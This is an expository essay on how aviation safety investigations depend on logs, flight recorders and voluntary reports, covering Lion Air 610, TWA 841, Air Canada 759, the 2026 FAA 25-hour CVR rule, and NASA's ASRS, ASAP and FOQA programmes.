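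The safety report could have supplied the missing clue about the trim, but the people who reviewed such reports worked from 08:30 to 17:30, Monday to Friday. October 28 was a Sunday, and flight 610 crashed two hours before their office opened on Monday.

Lion Air had a management pilot on call through the night whose duties included urgent safety matters, but this helped only if someone recognised that a matter was urgent. The airline's manual listed a flight control system malfunction as an example of a serious incident, which the captain had to report by the quickest available means. Flight 043 appears to fit that description, but a captain who believed he had an instrument fault might not have thought so.

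### What the crew of flight 610 could know

The log was in the cockpit the next morning, and the captain's duties included examining it. The CVR recorded the crew discussing a radio navigation device that was out of service, but nothing about the previous flight's faults. They may have read the entry without talking about it. If they did, they learned from it that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that an engineer had dealt with the problem, but not that the stick shaker had run all the way from Bali or that two switches had stopped the nose-down trim.

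Flight 610 took off shortly after 06:20. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and soon the first officer announced that the airspeeds disagreed. He asked whether the captain wanted to return, but the captain did not answer. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer took more than a minute to find. While he read it aloud, he also had to answer air traffic controllers, who kept giving the crew new headings.

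MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and for several minutes the captain kept trimming it back up. Then he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's trim inputs were shorter than the automatic ones, so the stabiliser moved further towards nose-down. He pulled back on his control column with up to 93 pounds of force, but the aircraft dived. Both recorders stopped about a minute after he took control. The FDR logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands with the flaps up, and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots.

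Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know "why one crew was able to cope" and the next was not. Part of the answer is that the crew of flight 043 used the cutout switches, while the crew of flight 610 never identified the problem as runaway trim. Using the switches, as the crew had the night before, would have cut power to the motor that was driving the nose down, and the crew of flight 610 could have learned to try this from one line in the log.

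### Why an honest entry was incomplete

The captain's own view of the fault explains much of what he left out, and KNKT does not present him as hiding anything. He thought the airspeed data was wrong. The 737 already had a speed trim function that moves the stabiliser automatically as speed changes, so wrong speed readings seemed to explain the strange trim movements. The checklist for unreliable airspeed also warns that the stick shaker may operate erroneously, so a pilot who had read it could reasonably regard the shaking as a symptom of the fault he was already reporting. But he was too ready to report a diagnosis when the engineer needed the symptoms, including those the captain thought he could explain.

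The airline's instructions contributed to the omissions. They required the captain to enter all "discrepancies and mechanical irregularities" in enough detail to help the engineers, which should have covered the stick shaker. But they did not require pilots to report using a guarded switch in flight, although a crew that has to cut power to part of the flight controls has learned something important about the aircraft.

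The airline's operations manual also did not require pilots to enter Boeing's fault codes, eight-digit numbers that lead an engineer directly to a procedure. Without a code, a search for "IAS Disagree" found 737 tasks containing at least one of the two words. This was a weakness in the system, but it probably wasn't decisive that night, because the engineer found the procedure for the altitude disagreement anyway, and the entry would not have included a code for a fault the captain hadn't reported.

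Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' training, so the captain could not have named the system that was pushing the nose down. He could have described its behaviour, as he partly did in the safety report, but he had no reason to connect that behaviour with the angle-of-attack sensor.

The aircraft should also have displayed an AOA DISAGREE alert, for angle of attack. Boeing intended the alert to be standard, but the software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 percent of airlines had bought one, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. If the alert had appeared, the captain would probably have copied it into the log, as he did the other two disagreement messages, and the engineer would then have looked in the right part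 of the manual.

### How much the omission contributed

KNKT identified nine contributing factors, including the incomplete log entry, and did not rank them. Others were Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction, the decision to let MCAS rely on a single sensor, and the lack of guidance on MCAS. KNKT also listed the missing alert, the sensor's faulty calibration, the installation test, and how flight 610's crew handled the emergency. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) interprets the report to mean that Boeing was the catalyst but that the disaster also required the other failures.

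Better information could have kept the aircraft on the ground on the morning of flight 610, but the design would have remained dangerous whenever an angle-of-attack sensor failed. In November 2018, Boeing and the FAA warned pilots about false angle-of-attack readings and told them how to respond. In March 2019, another 737 MAX received false angle-of-attack data and crashed in Ethiopia, even though the warning had contained far more than anyone could have expected the captain of flight 043 to report.

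After KNKT published its findings, Boeing described changes to MCAS that would have protected both Lion Air crews even without a better log entry. The system would operate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push the nose down further than a pilot could counter by pulling on the control column.

### A complete recording that nobody had read

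Within hours of the crash, people were examining images of the log page, according to The Air Current. Searchers recovered the FDR's memory from the seabed on November 1. It held 1,790 parameters and about 69 hours of data from 19 flights, including 043 and 610. The left and right sensors had disagreed by about 21 degrees throughout flight 043. Every item missing from the captain's entry was in the data or could be worked out from it.

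The CVR was less useful for flight 043. Divers did not recover its memory until January 2019, and it held just over two hours of sound, all from the morning of the accident. The recorder had recorded over what flight 043's pilots said to each other when they cut off the trim.

The FDR data could have exposed the faulty sensor while the aircraft was in Jakarta overnight, but nobody had a reason to download them. The engineer had a log entry and a troubleshooting manual, and the tests passed. Airlines routinely analyse flight data, but mainly to find patterns across many flights, not to decide whether an aircraft can leave in the morning.

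Reading the data also takes some knowledge of what to look for. On November 6, after the FDR had been recovered, Manila Bulletin's *Lion Air jet had damaged airspeed indicator on last 4 flights* (2018) reported that investigators planned to inspect airspeed indicators and did not yet know where the fault lay. They had every parameter available and still described the problem much as the captain had, so an engineer with a few hours in the middle of the night might not have done better.

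An automatic check could have found this fault without anyone searching through 1,790 parameters. Boeing had already specified one, the AOA DISAGREE alert, which was supposed to appear when the two sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds in flight. They differed by twice that angle throughout flight 043. A working alert would have appeared to both pilots soon after they left Denpasar, leaving the rest of the flight and a night on the ground to act on it.

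## TWA 841 and Air Canada 759: investigations without a voice recording

The Lion Air investigators could at least recover recordings of the accident. In two American cases, the pilots survived a near-disaster and could describe it, but the NTSB had no recording of what they said during it. On TWA flight 841, in 1979, most of the voice recorder's tape was blank. The NTSB held the captain responsible, and the case became a dispute about whether three pilots were telling the truth. On Air Canada flight 759, in 2017, the recorder recorded over the relevant audio before investigators could get it. That case helped bring about the FAA's 25-hour rule for voice recorders, issued in February 2026.

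### Sixty-three seconds over Michigan

On the night of April 4, 1979, TWA flight 841, a Boeing 727 with 89 people on board, was cruising on autopilot at 39,000 feet near Saginaw, Michigan. According to the NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-31, N840TW, Near Saginaw, Michigan* (1981), the aircraft rolled right, went into a spiral dive and fell to about 5,000 feet in 63 seconds. Captain Harvey Gibson pulled out of the dive at up to 6 g and landed in Detroit 43 minutes after the trouble began. Eight passengers had minor injuries.

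Gibson told investigators that he was sorting charts in the bag beside his seat when he felt a buzzing, which became a light shaking within two or three seconds. He looked at his instruments and saw the aircraft banking to the right, although the autopilot was steering left. He disconnected the autopilot, turned the control wheel almost fully left and then pushed the left rudder pedal, but the roll continued. Only Gibson watched the roll begin, because the first officer was calculating the ground speed and the flight engineer was facing his own panel. At about 15,000 feet Gibson called for the landing gear to be lowered, and the crew heard a noise like an explosion. The aircraft slowed, and he managed to level the wings.

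In Detroit, the No. 7 slat was missing from the front edge of the right wing. Slats are panels that slide forward to give the wing more lift at low speed, and pilots normally extend them together with the flaps at the back of the wing, using a single lever. TWA's handbook set 25,000 feet as the maximum altitude for flying with them extended. Searchers found the slat in two pieces about seven miles north of Saginaw, but they never found most of the hydraulic actuator that had moved it.

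### Four traces and nine minutes of tape

Flight 841 carried an early foil FDR, whose four traces did not include bank angle or the position of the slats or flap lever. The recorder's mechanism was so worn that the heading trace sometimes ran backwards in time.

The investigators still learned a surprising amount from the flight data. At one point the recorded heading jumped by 5 degrees in half a second, faster than the aircraft could have turned. The gyroscope that measures heading gives false readings when an aircraft banks, so the investigators mounted one on a tilting table and measured its errors. They concluded that a quick roll to the left had caused the jump, so the aircraft must already have rolled some way to the right.

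Quite different manoeuvres could leave nearly the same marks on the foil. In 118 simulator trials, two came close to the recorded airspeed, altitude and acceleration. In one, the pilot waited at least 17 seconds before correcting the roll, and the aircraft kept rolling right. In the other, he reacted after about 12 seconds, and the aircraft rolled 285 degrees to the left before the roll reversed. Neither matched the heading trace throughout. The NTSB settled on a third version, in which Gibson stopped the first roll at about 35 degrees, brought the wings nearly level, and lost control when the aircraft rolled right again. This version fits the heading trace almost exactly, though partly because the investigators had derived its bank angles from that trace.

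The CVR was undamaged, but 21 minutes of its 30-minute tape were blank. The other nine minutes held only conversation on the ground in Detroit, including a request for a bus to collect the passengers. A button in the cockpit could erase the whole tape, but only on the ground with the parking brake on. Gibson said he usually pressed it at the end of a flight to prevent inappropriate use of the conversations. He could not recall doing so that night. The other two flight crew members said they had neither pressed it nor seen him press it.

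Even without the erasure, the tape would not have included the dive, which began 43 minutes before the landing. The NTSB acknowledged this but thought the last 25 minutes or more before the landing could have provided clues. That figure is too high, because the recorder ran for nine minutes after the erasure and would have recorded over its oldest nine minutes of sound. The investigators lost at most 21 minutes of sound to the erasure, some of it recorded on the ground. Those minutes still mattered, because three people who had just survived such a dive would surely have talked about what caused it. If they had no idea, the tape would have been their best defence.

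### The case for the flap lever

The NTSB started with the missing No. 7 slat. In the simulator, extending that slat alone always rolled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot could not stop the roll. The investigators also sent false signals to the autopilot and the yaw damper, which makes small automatic rudder movements, but pilots easily corrected the effects.

Investigators next had to explain how a slat could come out at 39,000 feet. Hydraulic pressure and a mechanical lock both held it in, and the airflow pressed on it with about 700 pounds of force. If the pressure and the lock had both failed, warning lights would have come on, and the crew had seen none. A fractured actuator piston could have released the slat, but no 727 had had one in 36 million flight hours.

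In October 1980, Boeing flew another 727 in similar conditions and extended slats 2, 3, 6 and 7, the four that come out at the lever's first setting. The test aircraft slowed by half a knot per second, as flight 841 had when the shaking began. The acceleration traces from both aircraft, magnified 200 times, also showed a vibration of six cycles per second. The NTSB concluded that the crew of flight 841 had extended all four slats.

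In its reconstruction, the crew tried to extend the flaps by two degrees without the slats, probably to improve the aircraft's performance. David Learmount writes in Flight International that they allegedly did this by tripping the circuit breakers for the slats. The slats came out anyway, and when the crew retracted the flaps and slats, the No. 7 slat, which was already out of alignment, jammed.

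Parts of this argument are weaker than they look. Six cycles per second was about the fastest vibration that either FDR could register, so the two aircraft could have been shaking at different, higher rates. The test aircraft had a different autopilot and a maintenance switch in the wrong position, and the NTSB needed simulations to explain why the two acceleration traces otherwise looked so different. The test also cast doubt on the motive, because two degrees of flap without slats made the aircraft slightly slower. Pilots might have believed in the trick anyway, but the NTSB had no direct evidence that this crew did. It admitted that it could not determine conclusively why anyone would have extended the slats.

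To rule out a mechanical failure, the NTSB relied partly on the crew's statement that no warning lights had come on, but it rejected their statement that nobody had touched the lever. These judgments could be consistent, because the pilots had an obvious motive to deny moving the lever but no reason to hide a warning light, which would have helped them. Still, if the three men had testified falsely about the lever, their account of the lights was weak evidence.

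### The crew's answer

All three men denied moving any control that could have extended the flaps or slats. Francis McAdams, one of the three NTSB members who voted on the report, approved it "reluctantly". He objected mainly to how the agency had treated this denial. The pilots had first testified eight days after the dive, before the simulator trials, the test flight or the analysis of the FDR data. When the NTSB questioned them again in January 1980, it asked only where the flight engineer had been at the time. McAdams had wanted a complete new deposition so that the crew could respond to the evidence, but the other members disagreed. He also thought Gibson had reacted quickly and reasonably to the roll, whereas the official finding called his control inputs "untimely".

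McAdams was right about the testimony. The captain of US Airways 1549 remembered holding a speed he had not held, and investigators learned from the error because they could compare his account with the flight data. The TWA pilots never had the chance to explain the jump in heading or the loss of speed.

Learmount summarises a rival explanation from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union. According to ALPA, a bolt in the right outboard aileron, one of the surfaces that roll the aircraft, had broken from metal fatigue and let the aileron float upwards. A fault in the automatic rudder control then made the roll worse, and Gibson recovered only when the lower rudder lost hydraulic power. ALPA also cited Boeing's view that an extended slat would most likely have torn off at about 32,000 feet, early in the dive. If so, losing the slat cannot explain a recovery that came much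 lower down.

The NTSB had considered the aileron bolt. It could not establish when the bolt broke, but it calculated that the autopilot could easily have corrected for the floating aileron. It had also tested the yaw dampers after the accident and found they worked. ALPA's point about where the slat came off is a good one, but the foil shows no trace of either the rudder fault ALPA proposed or the flap lever movement the NTSB proposed.

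Air Facts Journal's *The NTSB Got It Wrong on TWA Flight 841* (2025) shows how long the dispute has lasted. Its writer, a retired TWA 727 captain and a friend of Gibson, visited all three crew members at their hotel the next day and found that the two pilots' accounts matched. The agreement is weak evidence, because the first officer had not seen the roll begin and the crew had already had hours to talk. His better argument is that extending the flaps makes a loud hydraulic noise, which he believes the NTSB never asked the passengers about. In the comments, two pilots say they flew 727s for the same Bolivian airline in 1978. One describes using the flap trick there, and the other cannot remember anyone doing it.

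### What the erased tape counted for

The foil and the wreckage could show at most that the slats had been out, not that a crew member had moved the lever. One more trace on the foil, recording the lever's position, would have settled the question. Investigators instead had to decide whether an unlikely series of mechanical failures had occurred or three men with reason to protect their careers had given a false account. How far they trusted Gibson affected that decision.

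The NTSB wrote that it had to comment on the erasure because it was rejecting part of Gibson's account. It called the erasure "a factor we cannot ignore and cannot sanction", and found it hard to accept that Gibson could have erased the recording out of routine habit after a flight that had nearly ended in disaster. According to Learmount, ALPA believed that this suspicion had biased the investigators from the beginning. ALPA also said that the investigators had accused Gibson without checking whether the damage to the aircraft could have caused the erasure. The NTSB's report does mention tests of the recorder in the aircraft, which found no electrical faults.

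The erasure is weak evidence about the flaps. A pilot with something to hide would have had a reason to press the erase button, but so would a pilot who pressed it after every flight because he distrusted whoever might listen. The NTSB's technical argument supports its conclusion that the No. 7 slat was extended, and gives some support for the other three being extended too. The argument is much weaker on who extended them and why, and the erasure isn't enough to establish either.

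Gibson petitioned the NTSB to reopen the investigation, and when it refused, he asked a federal court to review the refusal. In a ruling published by Leagle, a legal reporting site, the court dismissed his case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never considered whether he was right. *Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, an article by the law firm Kreindler, describes a similar decision about another crash, in which the court reasoned that an NTSB finding of probable cause doesn't determine anyone's rights or obligations.

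After Boeing 737s crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, Gibson hoped that concern about flight control failures would get him another hearing. Keith Hagy of ALPA told Learmount that people now recognised many old NTSB reports as wrong, but nobody had the resources to re-examine them.

### Air Canada 759

One night in July 2017, controllers at San Francisco cleared an Air Canada Airbus A320 to land, but the crew lined up with a taxiway parallel to the runway. Four airliners were waiting on the taxiway. The A320 descended to 100 feet and passed over two of them before it began to climb, then flew over the other two.

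According to the FAA's 2026 rule, the Air Canada 759 aircraft went back into service because it hadn't crashed, and the CVR recorded over the approach before the airline's managers understood how serious the incident had been. The CVR kept only two hours of audio, and the NTSB didn't learn of the incident until 46 hours later, so investigators had no recording of the approach.

The NTSB knew the aircraft's path, could question the pilots, and identified several serious safety issues. But it had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions, worked together or perceived what was in front of them. The audio would have shown what the pilots said on the final approach and during the climb away, and when. Their voices and the cockpit sounds might also have revealed how tired or busy they were.

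Interviews are a poor substitute for a voice recording. A pilot who has learned that he nearly landed on a row of aircraft can't easily recall how the lights looked to him before he knew. On flight 1549, the first officer's recorded commentary confirmed much of what he later told investigators. The crew of flight 759 may have been just as truthful, but the NTSB had no recording to check their account against.

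### Near misses and a two-hour loop

A serious crash usually cuts power to the CVR, preserving the last two hours of audio. After a lesser event, the recorder keeps running unless someone switches it off, and the aircraft may fly again the same day. A short loop is therefore more likely to overwrite the recording of an incident that everyone survives than that of a crash, even though the surviving pilots could help investigators interpret it.

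In October 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders and listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which a CVR had recorded over the evidence. In January 2024 it told the Department of Transportation that overwriting had hampered its investigation of at least 14 more events since 2018. The FAA cites both counts, but its own table for the period up to 2018 has 17 entries because it goes back to 2002 and includes one more event from 2003 to 2018. Most of the events in the table are undramatic, such as engine fires, bird strikes, burst tires and a collision with a tow tractor. The more alarming ones include a loss of pitch control during a takeoff from Austin in 2013.

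Europe and ICAO already required 25 hours on large aircraft built after January 1, 2021. The US Congress imposed the same duration on airliners in May 2024, while the FAA was still considering its own rule. The final US requirements apply to aircraft that need a CVR, according to when they were built:

| Aircraft | Built on or after |
|---|---|
| Airline aircraft, and other large transport types with 30 or more passenger seats | May 16, 2025 |
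| Other aircraft of at least 59,525 pounds, with 29 seats or fewer | February 2, 2027 |
| Other aircraft below that weight | February 2, 2029 |

A CVR runs whenever the aircraft has power, so a 25-hour recorder on an airliner that has power for half the day would start overwriting itself after about two days. The recording of flight 759's approach might just have survived the 46-hour delay. After the Austin incident, the NTSB had to wait four days, and a 25-hour recorder would probably have lost that evidence too. Someone still has to realise that an event was serious and stop the recorder in time.

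### What the longer loop costs

The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. The total cost over 20 years is $69.7 million at a 7 percent discount rate, or $6.6 million a year. The FAA did not estimate how many accidents the longer recordings would prevent, but it calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it saved five lives within the 20 years, valuing each life at $13.7 million.

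That comparison makes the rule look better than it should, because it discounts the costs but not the lives. Without discounting, the costs are about $151 million, or the equivalent of 11 lives. The FAA probably also overstates the costs, since it counts aircraft that would need the longer recorder anyway to fly abroad. Either way, the cost is small for an entire national fleet.

Twenty commenters, including the NTSB and the recorder manufacturer L3Harris, wanted the FAA to require new recorders in existing aircraft as well. The FAA counted 23,273 such aircraft and estimated that the equipment alone would cost about $582 million, or $25,000 per aircraft. L3Harris had counted only 8,243 aircraft, and the NTSB 13,500. The FAA explained that both had left out whole categories, such as smaller business aircraft. It applied its rule only to new aircraft, partly because of the cost and partly because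 Congress had already acted.

In 2024, Congress required existing airline aircraft, and other large transport types with 30 or more seats, to have 25-hour cockpit voice recorders by May 16, 2030. The requirement applies without any further rule. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice of August 2026, reminds operators of the deadline. Existing business jets and other small aircraft can keep their two-hour recorders.

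### Who gets to listen

Thirty-seven commenters on the FAA's proposal raised privacy concerns. Pilots' unions feared that people would leak or misuse the recordings. Some commenters predicted that pilots would talk less freely if an employer might misinterpret what they said, and that this could cause accidents. Others pointed out that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to an accident. The Independent Pilots Association said that some countries already used cockpit recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13.

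The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it to use a CVR recording to fine pilots or take action against their licences. It knew of no report that it had misused a recording or passed one to unauthorised people, and it judged that the benefit to investigators outweighed the risk. But it said it has no control over a recorder once it has gone back to the owner, and told pilots to raise any concerns with the airlines.

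This is a good answer to concerns about the FAA, but it doesn't address employers, who were the main worry of the pilots who expected to censor themselves. Gibson had given a similar reason for erasing his tapes in the 1970s. The longer loop makes the problem worse because it can hold a full day of conversation in which nothing went wrong.

The NTSB is under a stricter rule, a legal ban on releasing cockpit audio. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban to the crash of Delta flight 1141 in 1988. Shortly before takeoff, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits so that the jokes would be on the recorder if they crashed. The plane crashed moments later because the crew had not set the flaps and slats properly. The release of the audio humiliated the pilots and the airline, and Congress responded by banning such releases.

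### Speech from a picture

In May 2026 it emerged that the NTSB had unintentionally made some cockpit audio public. The agency was investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976, a cargo plane that went down just after takeoff from Louisville in November 2025, killing 15 people, including its three pilots. Investigators had heard an unexplained high-pitched ringing on the cockpit voice recorder. To study it, they made spectrograms, images that plot the frequencies in a sound against time. They then put these in the public docket, the online file of evidence for the case.

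Scott Manley, an engineer who makes videos about flight, saw the images and wrote on social media that the NTSB might have released the recording by accident. Some of his followers took this as a challenge. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, told NPR that he turned the images back into sound in about ten minutes. He used an AI tool to write the code, and he thinks a person could have written it by hand, but much more slowly. McElhone did not publish his version, but others published theirs.

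The NTSB responded by closing its entire docket system, which held the files of thousands of investigations, while it looked for similar images. Jennifer Homendy, the agency's chair, called posts that used the audio "disgusting" and "manipulated" and asked social media companies to remove them. She defended the ban, saying it protects privacy, investigations, and victims and their families.

Manley accepted that he should have told the NTSB privately. He also thought the pilots sounded calmer and more professional in the reconstructed audio than they had seemed in the transcript. He may be right, since a transcript loses tone of voice, but audio that software approximated from a picture is weak evidence of how calm someone was.

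Withholding spectrograms would also prevent outsiders from checking the kind of sound analysis that investigators used for the Learjet in South Carolina. NPR reported that by the end of May the NTSB had reopened most of its dockets but was still reviewing 41. Its investigators had not yet identified the ringing.

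## TWA 514 and NASA's confidential reporting system

In the earlier cases, investigators mostly questioned crews after an accident or a near-disaster. A voluntary report can reach a safety office before a hazard has killed anyone. The main American system for such reports grew out of the crash of TWA 514 in December 1974. About six weeks earlier, a pilot at another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach, landed safely and reported it to his company.

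### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to Dulles because of strong crosswinds. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the controller cleared the flight to approach runway 12 when it was 44 miles from the airport and level at 7,000 feet. He gave no altitude restriction. The captain took this to mean the crew could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, and the first officer began the descent. The aircraft hit the west slope of Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

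The approach relied on radio beacons that gave direction and distance but no slope to follow, so pilots had to step down through the minimum altitudes printed on a chart. The chart's side view covered only the last few miles and showed 1,800 feet. Its map view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a route leading to a point called Round Hill, which flight 514 had not yet reached. The CVR recorded the captain noticing the higher figure and discussing it with his crew. He decided it did not apply, because he was not on that route and the controller had cleared him for the approach.

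The pilot believed a controller would not clear him until he could descend safely. The controller expected him to follow the altitudes on the chart. Each thought the other was responsible for keeping the aircraft safely above the ground.

In October a captain at another airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, had read the chart in much the same way. The airline had started a programme in January 1974 that let pilots report safety problems anonymously, and had promised not to punish them for what they reported. The captain wrote that he had looked at the side view, seen 1,800 feet and overlooked the higher minimum. He had believed his clearance allowed him to descend at once. His report contained most of the reasoning that investigators later heard on flight 514's CVR.

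The abstract of *Early Warning*, a work on confidential reporting, describes the October crew as flying in good weather and seeing the mountain. According to the NTSB, the crew landed without incident and discovered the mistake when they reviewed the approach afterwards. If the NTSB is right, they could easily have missed the mistake, and their flight would then have looked like any other safe arrival.

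The airline followed up on the report by contacting the Dulles tower, and understood that controllers would in future issue this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and watch the flight on radar if they had time. It also asked several of its pilots to review the approach, and all of them read the chart correctly. This was a weak test, because a pilot reading a chart at a desk hasn't just received a clearance that seems to overrule it. The airline concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, but it sent its own crews a notice, which nobody passed on to TWA, warning that "cleared for approach" generally "put the flightcrew on their own".

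The FAA had received the same warning years before the crash. The US Air Force had questioned the procedure in 1967, and TWA wrote to the FAA in July 1970 that the situation was potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study, sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it six months later. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act among the contributing factors. The October report might have saved flight 514 if TWA's pilots had read it, but sending it to the FAA might have achieved no more than TWA's letter did.

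### Why NASA receives the reports

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing testified that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA responded in spring 1975 with its own reporting programme. It originally promised to take no disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days.

Despite this promise, the aviation community had misgivings about an enforcement agency collecting such reports, explains Reynard in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, writing as director of the system that replaced the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA researched aviation, including human error, but had no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

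The FAA still pays for much of the system, so NASA's independence depends on rules about staffing and confidentiality. NASA does not allow ASRS analysts, researchers or managers to have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, the FAA must not seek information that might identify the people involved in a reported incident, and NASA must not release it to the FAA. According to the circular, nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

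Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" means the FAA cannot use what a pilot writes as evidence against him, and a federal regulation has guaranteed this since 1979. "Transactional immunity" shields the pilot from a penalty in exchange for filing. Reynard thought a system like ASRS could perhaps start without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity. His view is worth taking seriously because he ran ASRS, but it has never been tested there because ASRS has always offered both protections.

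### From a report to an alert

Anyone can file a report online or by post, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details. NASA says two analysts screen each report within five working days. They look first for crimes, which NASA refers to the Justice Department and the FAA, and for accidents, which it refers to the NTSB and the FAA. In both cases it passes on the reporter's name.

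An analyst can telephone the reporter about anything unclear. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip, removes other identifying details from the report and eventually destroys the original. Analysts classify every report broadly but choose only some for full analysis and the public database. They combine several reports of the same event into a single database record.

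This protects the reporter but makes the report hard to check. Once the strip is gone, nobody at NASA can match a pilot's description with the FDR data from his flight. NASA warns users in *ASRS Database Online* that it "does not verify or validate reports". According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the FDR data. The captain of US Airways 1549 similarly misremembered his airspeed, but the investigators had his name and his flight recorder.

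When a report suggests a hazard, NASA can send an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. It sends an Alert Bulletin for an urgent problem and a For Your Information notice for a less urgent one, and it discusses some of these alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In 2023 one notice concerned pavement markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would repaint and enlarge an "X" and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the closed area for a taxiway. Another notice led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

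NASA cannot order any of these changes. In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins, according to Billings of NASA. It got responses to 108 of the bulletins, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action. ASRS could have carried the October 1974 warning to other airlines, but the FAA would still have had to decide whether to change the clearance.

The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 in its early days, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976, according to the April issue of its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026). In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, a little over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. That is about one alert for every 250 reports, compared with one for every 11 at the start. This drop does not show that reports have become less useful,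 because companies can now send NASA copies of their internal reports electronically, and many reports may concern hazards that NASA already knows about.

### The terms of the protection

Under the FAA's current circular, a pilot who has broken a regulation will not receive a fine or a licence suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
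- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law or regulations in an enforcement action during the five years before the event.
- The pilot can prove that he sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

The protection doesn't stop the FAA from recording a finding of violation or from investigating an event it learns about in another way, for example from a controller. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

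A pilot can file as many reports as he likes without losing the protection. But if the FAA finds him in violation and waives the penalty, that finding normally rules out another waiver for five years. Pilots sometimes describe the protection as usable once every five years, which is roughly correct.

The 10-day deadline used to be a problem because pilots often learned of a possible violation only when an inspector called several weeks later. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, many FAA officials accepted a report sent promptly after such a call. An earlier version of the circular then made this practice official.

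People disagree about how many reports are filed mainly to obtain the waiver. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* tells members that pilots often file for this reason. In AVweb's *NASA Forms*, a flight instructor warns colleagues that a local tower is reporting one pilot a week, "so have your NASA forms ready". The FAA thinks this motive is becoming the exception as people gain confidence in the system.

A pilot who files a report to protect himself can still be honest. Unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, the FAA can read it only after NASA has removed the identifying details. The pilot needs only the date-stamped strip to prove that he met the deadline, so he gains little by making his account more flattering. The waiver is more likely to skew which events pilots report. A pilot who strays from his assigned altitude has a strong reason to file, but only a sense of duty would lead him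 to report landing too fast if he broke no rule.

### Reporting to the company, and data from every flight

Airlines and charter companies also collect reports through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which each company runs for its own employees under an agreement with the FAA. A committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews the reports and agrees on what to do. The people who read ASAP reports are much closer to the event than those who read ASRS reports, and they can change a company's training or procedures themselves. But they include the employer and the regulator, so the reporter has to trust the agreement more.

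Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), which European airlines usually call flight data monitoring, doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. Airlines regularly copy flight data from a quick access recorder, which is easier to download than the crash-protected FDR, and software checks every flight for values outside set limits. A Flight Safety Foundation article describes a version for corporate aircraft that flags an approach if the aircraft is too far above or below the glide path or out of line with the runway, or if the ground-proximity system warns about its rate of descent.

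FOQA also covers uneventful flights, so it can produce rates. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that unstable approaches in the corporate programme fell from 12.8 percent in 2006 to 4.5 percent in 2009. However, more companies joined during those years, and they may already have been flying better approaches, which would explain part of the drop.

Reports cannot support such a calculation. During the first half of 2025, monthly ASAP reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a programme for many small operators, fell by about 30 percent, from 210 to 146. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists several possible explanations, including the season, better training, safer flying and lower participation. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) finds lower participation more likely because NASA's intake stayed high. That comparison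 isn't decisive, because most people who report to NASA don't work for charter companies. Nobody can tell from the count alone whether safety improved, worsened or stayed the same.

### An unstable approach, measured and explained

Pilots aim for a stabilised approach, in which the aircraft is at the right speed, rate of descent and flap setting well before it reaches the runway. This phase gets attention because approach and landing take up 4 percent of flight time but account for 49 percent of commercial jet mishaps, according to *Examining Unstable Approach Predictors Using Flight Data Monitoring Information* (Carroll, 2020).

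Suppose an airline requires crews to abandon a landing unless, at 1,000 feet above the runway, the flaps are in their landing position, the speed is within 10 knots of the target, and the plane is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute. FOQA software flags a flight that passed 1,000 feet with its flaps still moving, 22 knots above the target speed and descending at 1,350 feet per minute. The crew landed anyway, without damage.

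The airline can tell from the data that the crew broke its rule, but not why. They may have planned the descent badly, had a technical problem or followed an instruction. The captain explains in the report: "The controller offered us a shorter route and we took it because we were late. We were high from then on. I thought we'd have the speed under control by 500 feet."

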